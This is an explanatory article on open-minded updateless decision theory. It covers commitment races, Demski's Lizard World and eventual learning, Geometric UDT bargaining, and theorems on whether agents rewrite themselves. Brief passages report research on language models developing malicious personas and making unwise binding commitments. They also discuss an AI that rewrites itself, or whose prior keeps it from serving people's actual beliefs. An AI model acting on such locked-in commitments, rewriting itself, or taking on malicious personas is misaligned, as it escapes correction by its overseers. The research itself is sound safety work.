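On this view, EA-OMU does not remove the trade-off. Soto reads it as a study of which partial commitments look beneficial given what we now know about game theory, and he noted that others disagreed. A commenter defended the proposal, arguing that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as a rival that punishes open-minded agents, it can take that reason into account under EA-OMU and stop. If it knows of no such reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does harm, so the agent may as well stay open-minded. This defense answers the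 charge that the rule is incoherent, but the trade-off remains because an agent that stops being open-minded goes back to a fixed commitment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and an early writer on updateless decision theories, objected to Soto's whole picture of updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a terror of information. An updateless agent learns by responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant. The only exception is when a rival punishes it for knowing something, and Yudkowsky held that such a rival should lose by doing so.

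Soto agreed that an updateless agent can look at anything, and admitted that he had caricatured it as scared. He saw the question as whether its actions should depend on what it sees. Agents with different priors will answer this differently, and may then come into conflict.

Yudkowsky's description fits an Alice who knows about both types from the start. Watching the predictor's move doesn't harm her, because her plan already covers it. But the description doesn't fit if she has never thought of the crazy type, since her past self had no view about what to do if she discovered it. Under EA-OMU, discovering the crazy type hurts her when she faces a normal predictor, and the predictor gains by causing the discovery.

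### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that follows EA-OMU today might decide to bind itself to its current policy for good. Macé and colleagues think that it would want to do this only if at least one of three things is true:

- Open-mindedness takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse.
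- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore makes a more effective commitment.

The first could matter to an agent that is short of time, and the second to one that expects rivals to manipulate it. But the third is closest to the cause of commitment races. It holds in Alice's game, where a normal predictor swerves if Alice is closed-minded and dares if she is open-minded.

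Before the game starts, she has not yet thought of the crazy type, but she may suspect that there are rivals she has not imagined and that some of them would crash into a closed-minded agent. If she gives such rivals a total probability of c and expects every other rival to exploit her if she stays open-minded, then open-mindedness gets her −1 whoever she meets, and closed-mindedness gets her −10c on average. She should therefore close her mind if c is below 1/10. If only half of the ordinary rivals would know how to exploit her, the threshold falls to about 1/19.

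An agent that has thought very little about what it might be missing could easily put c below either figure. It would then lock in its policy when it knows least, which EA-OMU was meant to prevent. If two agents with different ideas of fairness both do this, they end up in the same position as Kokotajlo's two systems. The authors said they might write a follow-up on this question, and that it would need a model of what an agent believes about its own future beliefs, which their framework lacks.

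### What AI developers can do with it

The proposal contains no recommendations for designing AI systems; Macé and colleagues listed these as future work. Soto suggested that if developers saw an early AI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it ideas that are fairly certain to be safe to know, such as safe Pareto improvements.

These changes to how parties bargain, called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), must leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. For example, two AI systems might agree that if their negotiations are about to end in war, they will simulate the war and divide what they are fighting over according to the result. Each can bargain as hard as before, but neither suffers the destruction. In Chicken, an equivalent change would replace a crash that gives each driver a payoff of -10 with one that gives each -5. This is safe only if both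 drivers go on choosing as though the payoff were still -10. If they swerve less often because crashes have become milder, they could end up worse off.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) does not require the parties to agree on what is fair, so it could limit the damage even when a race has left them with incompatible commitments. But an AI that commits too early might rule out SPIs before it has thought of them.

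The Center on Long-Term Risk has since put more of its effort elsewhere. In its *2025 Plans*, it said most of its research would be experiments with large language models, partly to build working relationships with AI companies and the wider safety community. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The experimental work came to focus on how models develop malicious personas, and the conceptual work on SPIs.

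According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had begun drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use SPIs. They were still considering open-mindedness as well, and might combine these policies with other measures, such as getting AIs to think about "open-minded decision theory". They had also studied how attempts to promote SPIs might make them less likely.

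In April 2026 CLR published a research agenda on SPIs. It then began testing whether language models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule SPIs out. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions these tests only briefly, but they address a danger close to the one that prompted the 2023 proposal. CLR was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. A severe shortage of researchers was holding the work back, and CLR planned a four-week course that August to train more.

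## Abram Demski's case for letting the prior change with learning

EA-OMU lets an agent change its prior when it thinks of something new. But an agent whose prior included the truth from the start, along with many falsehoods, might still never act on the evidence that distinguishes them. Abram Demski, who works on decision theory and AI safety, addressed this problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a LessWrong essay from August 2024.

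When decision theorists write that a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging, they assume that its prior matches the problem description, with a fair coin and nothing else that bears on the choice. Demski asks how the agent got such a convenient prior. A realistic agent has to learn what situation it is in, which requires a broad prior that gives some probability to a huge range of worlds, including some very strange ones. One example is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs.

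### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50 percent chance of ending up on Earth and a 50 percent chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour and richly reward any agent whose policy is to act updatefully. The agent finds itself on Earth, where someone offers it the counterfactual mugging. If the lizards' reward is large enough, a UDT agent refuses to pay, however certain it is that it is on Earth. It still chooses the policy that is best by its prior, which gives Lizard World a 50 percent chance.

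With the stakes used earlier, paying is worth $450 in expectation on Earth, so the agent refuses if the lizard reward is above $450. If its prior gave Lizard World only a 1 percent chance, the reward would have to be above $44,550 (own calculation).

One reader objected that ordinary Bayesians face strange hypotheses too. Someone might start out convinced that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. A sensible prior would presumably give such ideas very little weight, and a UDT agent could use the same prior. Demski replied that an updateful agent has other defences. Evidence can lower the probability of the strange hypothesis, and people can correct the agent's estimates of its actions' value. Neither helps a UDT agent, because learning that it is on Earth does not reduce the weight its prior gives Lizard World.

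Another reader suggested that worlds rewarding a given behaviour might roughly cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski didn't expect everything to cancel, but he admitted he had overstated his case. He now claimed that other possible worlds would probably often influence a UDT agent with a broad prior more than what it knew about its own world, unless someone had designed the prior to avoid this.

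Plain UDT does learn in some problems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where the agent can watch some practice tosses before deciding whether to risk $10 for $100. If the mugger predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays as long as the chance of losing is below 10/11. If the mugger averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the practice tosses and always pays. So a UDT agent acts on evidence when what it does in one possible world has no effect on the others. Lizard World does not meet this condition, because the lizards reward the agent for what it would do on Earth.

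*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a similar worry about AI. It warns that an updateless AI's prior would keep influencing its decisions however much evidence it saw. Its beliefs would therefore never fully merge with those of the people it was supposed to serve, and those people would be worse off. The post is more critical of updatelessness than Demski is. It argues that people who have not bound themselves in advance should be glad they haven't, and should not make sacrifices for the sake of imaginary worlds.

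### Paying every week for one coin toss

Demski's other example is a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. Each week the mugger asks you for $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have given you $10,000 in every week in which she predicted that you would have paid.

Under the prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent that can afford it pays every week forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week, after giving up $10,000 to benefit a world that never existed. He expects the unease to be stronger if the mugger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

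Several readers felt no unease. One pointed out that the arrangement is much like a single mugging in which the mugger asks for a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World makes the point better.

### Eventual learning

The essay proposes a condition called *eventual learning*. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have after updating on everything it observed up to time n. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_{f(t)}, where f(t) can lag behind t but must grow without limit. The agent therefore updates on old observations while remaining updateless about recent ones.

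Suppose the lag is 50 weeks. An agent that hears the result of the weekly mugger's coin toss in week 1 pays through week 50 and stops in week 51, when its working prior first includes the result. If the mugger tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its working prior always gives the latest toss even odds. An agent on Earth also eventually stops trying to please the lizards.

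Demski offers this condition mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning, and he does not fully endorse it. The condition does not specify how long the lag should be, and an agent with no lag is updateful.

He also considers keeping plain UDT and looking for a prior that avoids the problem. This sets a stricter condition, that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ. Because this includes P₀, the agent's original prior and its later beliefs must eventually recommend the same acts. No agent can meet this condition in the weekly mugging, where P₀ always favours paying and every later set of beliefs favours refusing. The prior would have to exclude worlds in which one event matters forever. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the real world may be like this, and he leaves open whether a suitable prior exists.

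The Center on Long-Term Risk's version allows much less change to the prior. Clifton commented on the essay that in the original formulation an agent revises its prior only by becoming aware of new possibilities or by "philosophy", meaning reflection on how priors should be set. An agent that had always known about Lizard World could decide on reflection that 50 percent was an absurd figure, but it could not use the fact that it had found itself on Earth as a reason to lower it. In the weekly mugging, the agent would pay forever, since it never thinks of anything new.

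Demski's LessWrong entry on open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, uses his broader definition of the idea as any attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches by allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This definition includes eventual learning as well as Macé and colleagues' rules.

The difference matters for commitment races. An agent that follows eventual learning will in time act as though it had updated on a rival's commitment, as it would with any other fact. The delay protects the agent in a quick game of Chicken, but in a standoff that lasts for years, a rival could commit and wait for the agent to give way. An EA-OMU agent would hold out if it already knew about such rivals and thought them rare.

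### Not knowing which prior is right

Demski makes his main argument for updating the prior in a dialogue with a sceptical Bayesian. Suppose humans know exactly what they value, can build a working UDT agent to pursue it, and only have to choose its prior. The sceptic says they should give it their own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice things they value for the sake of worlds they don't believe in.

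People do not know precisely what their own prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and a superintelligent AI could work out which is right. If the AI gives each candidate equal weight and never updates on the answer, the wrong one might still lead it to do something catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The sceptic agrees that the AI should learn which prior to use. Demski replies that people, too, are still working out which prior they ought to have, and should change it as they learn.

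The sceptic also argues that an agent has to trust its own prior because, judged by that prior, no other beliefs are more accurate. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. An agent can, without contradiction, expect its future beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be. An ideal UDT agent could plan for every set of beliefs it might later reach, but a real one may be unable to represent beliefs as large as its own, or larger. His argument is therefore similar to that of Macé and colleagues, whose agents cannot plan for what they have not thought of.

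Martín Soto doubted that uncertainty about the right prior lets an agent avoid the trade-off between learning and commitment. He argued that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because a rival might punish the agent even for updating on which beliefs it endorses. He thought researchers should instead study the particular priors humans have and the particular environment they live in.

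Demski was willing to assume that such punishment doesn't happen in order to get clean theoretical results, provided that the resulting theory still behaved tolerably when the assumption failed. He added that an agent facing the same offer many times could accept it sometimes and refuse it at other times. Soto answered that this only spreads the choice over many occasions, since the agent still has to accept or refuse on each one.

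### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's 2024 essay offered motivation more than a worked-out rule. He gave a rule in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), partly in response to a commenter, cousin_it, who had argued that plain UDT can already learn what people value.

Suppose that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and are about to build a superintelligence that will find out which within three seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong product is worth nothing. The AI has four possible policies:

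| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans do value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, a UDT agent makes whatever it learns humans value, as cousin_it argued. In the right-hand column, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans love puppies.

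The right-hand column describes values that Demski calls "nosy neighbors". If humans love puppies in this way, they also want puppies to exist in the world where humans love rainbows. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true, and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two worlds exists, but people in it might care about what happens in a detailed simulation of the other, or about patterns in pure mathematics. Demski could have given such values a probability of zero, but he thinks human values may be like this.

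*Geometric UDT* treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI follows the updateful policy, which here means making whatever humans turn out to value. A policy's gain under each hypothesis is how much better it is than this fallback if that hypothesis is true. The AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

When both worlds count equally, the fallback is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows raises the rainbow figure by 100 but lowers the puppy figure by 90, so bargaining rules it out. Bargaining also rules out always making puppies, for the same reason.

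The two remaining policies, making what humans value and making what they don't, tie (own calculation). Both produce puppies in one world and rainbows in the other, so they are worth the same 90 and 100, and the rule cannot choose between them. The tie breaks if each hypothesis gives slightly more weight to its own world. If the other world counts for 99 percent as much, the perverse policy of making what humans don't value is worse than the fallback by 0.9 under one hypothesis and by 1 under the other. But two negative gains multiply to a positive number, as one commenter noticed, so the rule must first exclude any policy that is worse than the fallback under some hypothesis.

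In this example, bargaining gets the AI back to what an updateful agent would have done anyway, but it makes a difference when there is something to trade. Suppose the other world counts equally again, but each product is twice as valuable when made in the world where humans don't value it, perhaps because the materials are cheaper there. The AI then makes rainbows in the puppy-lovers' world and puppies in the rainbow-lovers' world, which is worth 180 and 200 instead of 90 and 100 (own example). The puppy-lovers benefit from this trade by their own nosy values. But if the AI has overestimated how nosy they are, they get a universe full of rainbows and nothing they care about in return.

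### What the bargaining rule leaves open

Another commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, because if neither hypothesis depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this is right if the even odds describe what people actually want. But if people have definite values they have not yet identified, he would choose a guarantee that holds whatever those values are over the highest average.

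Demski also argued that his rule is better by people's true values, whichever they turn out to be. This is correct if only the actual world counts, but not if values are fully nosy, because rainbow-lovers then get 200 from an AI that always makes rainbows and 100 from one that bargains. The rule does guarantee that the outcome is no worse, by any hypothesis about people's values, than it would be with an updateful AI. In this example, the guarantee lowers expected value by 5 points and ensures that puppy-lovers get something.

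The rule also breaks down if the prior contains two exactly opposed hypotheses, such as one on which humans love puppies and one on which they hate them just as much. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they cannot both gain more than zero. The whole product is then zero, even for a policy that benefits every other hypothesis. Demski acknowledges this problem and expects machine learning to commonly produce sets of hypotheses in which each has an opposite. He suggests that the policy might only need to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes humanity's real values, but does not say how to choose one.

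The agent's choices also depend heavily on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If it treats the whole prior as one hypothesis, *Geometric UDT* reduces to plain UDT. If it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, it never pays, because paying is always worse than the fallback in the world where it loses the toss. In his 2024 essay, Demski had reached a more moderate answer by measuring wealth from zero. In his example, an agent with $500 faces the weekly mugger five times, and he multiplies its final wealth in the two worlds. Paying twice gives the largest product, with $300 in one world and $20,500 in the other. If he had measured gains from the $500 that an updateful agent keeps, as Geometric UDT later did, the agent would never have paid.

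A UDT agent with a different prior could also follow the policy that comes out of the bargaining. Demski contrasts the agent's "honest" prior with the "fair" prior that would justify the bargain. In the nosy version of the example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of 1/2, which makes all four policies equally good (own calculation). This change of prior connects the rule to open-minded updatelessness, although the rule starts from a fixed list of hypotheses and does not cover what happens when the agent thinks of a new one.

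### Would an updateless agent stay updateless?

Demski's sceptic also objects that an agent that expects to update later will disagree with its future self, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to be updateless. In the weekly mugging, an agent that knows it will stop paying in week 51 would prefer, judging by its original prior, to commit itself to keep paying. A UDT agent supposedly has no such motive, but Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved this.

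Demski and colleagues proved versions of it the following year, in what they describe as mathematical sketches. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If, by the agent's prior, a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour and not on whether the agent rewrites itself, then for any policy that involves rewriting, there is an equally good one that does not. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

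They found this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its entire policy in one calculation. But an agent that chooses one act at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose it must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and it can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red now.

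Their main theorem shows that such an agent would not strictly prefer to rewrite itself either, but the theorem needs stronger assumptions. For instance, each rewrite can change only one future decision, and the agent must not underestimate how good its future choices will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst, argued in a comment on the 2024 essay that updateless agents would probably rewrite themselves. His argument concerns agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent's later decision may be correlated with different things than its earlier decision was, and the earlier self has no reason to want the later self to act on correlations that only the later decision has.

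In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives a related example. Two agents each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. An updateless successor would pay, because it expects a similar successor on the other side to do the same. But if the builder doesn't think its choice is evidence about what the other side will do, it saves a dollar by building a successor that never pays. The builders in this example are ordinary updateful agents, and Finnveden thinks the reasoning extends to updateless ones.

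He accepted that his argument would fail if deciding in advance to take an act always had the same correlations as taking it later. The theorems assume something very similar when they treat rewriting oneself to behave a certain way as equivalent to behaving that way. Finnveden thought this was a big assumption in practice. A person programming an early AI probably decides in much the same way as other people, while the superintelligence that AI becomes a thousand years later would have more in common with other superintelligences. Demski replied that results of this kind always rest on assumptions, and that it is more useful to ask when an agent would preserve itself than whether it would.

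Even if the assumptions hold, the theorems do not show that the agent's prior is a good one. They use that prior to evaluate every policy, so an agent that takes orders from imaginary lizards would be content to keep doing so.

Demski has since given lower priority to combining UDT with learning, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He now studies when one updateful learner should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI.
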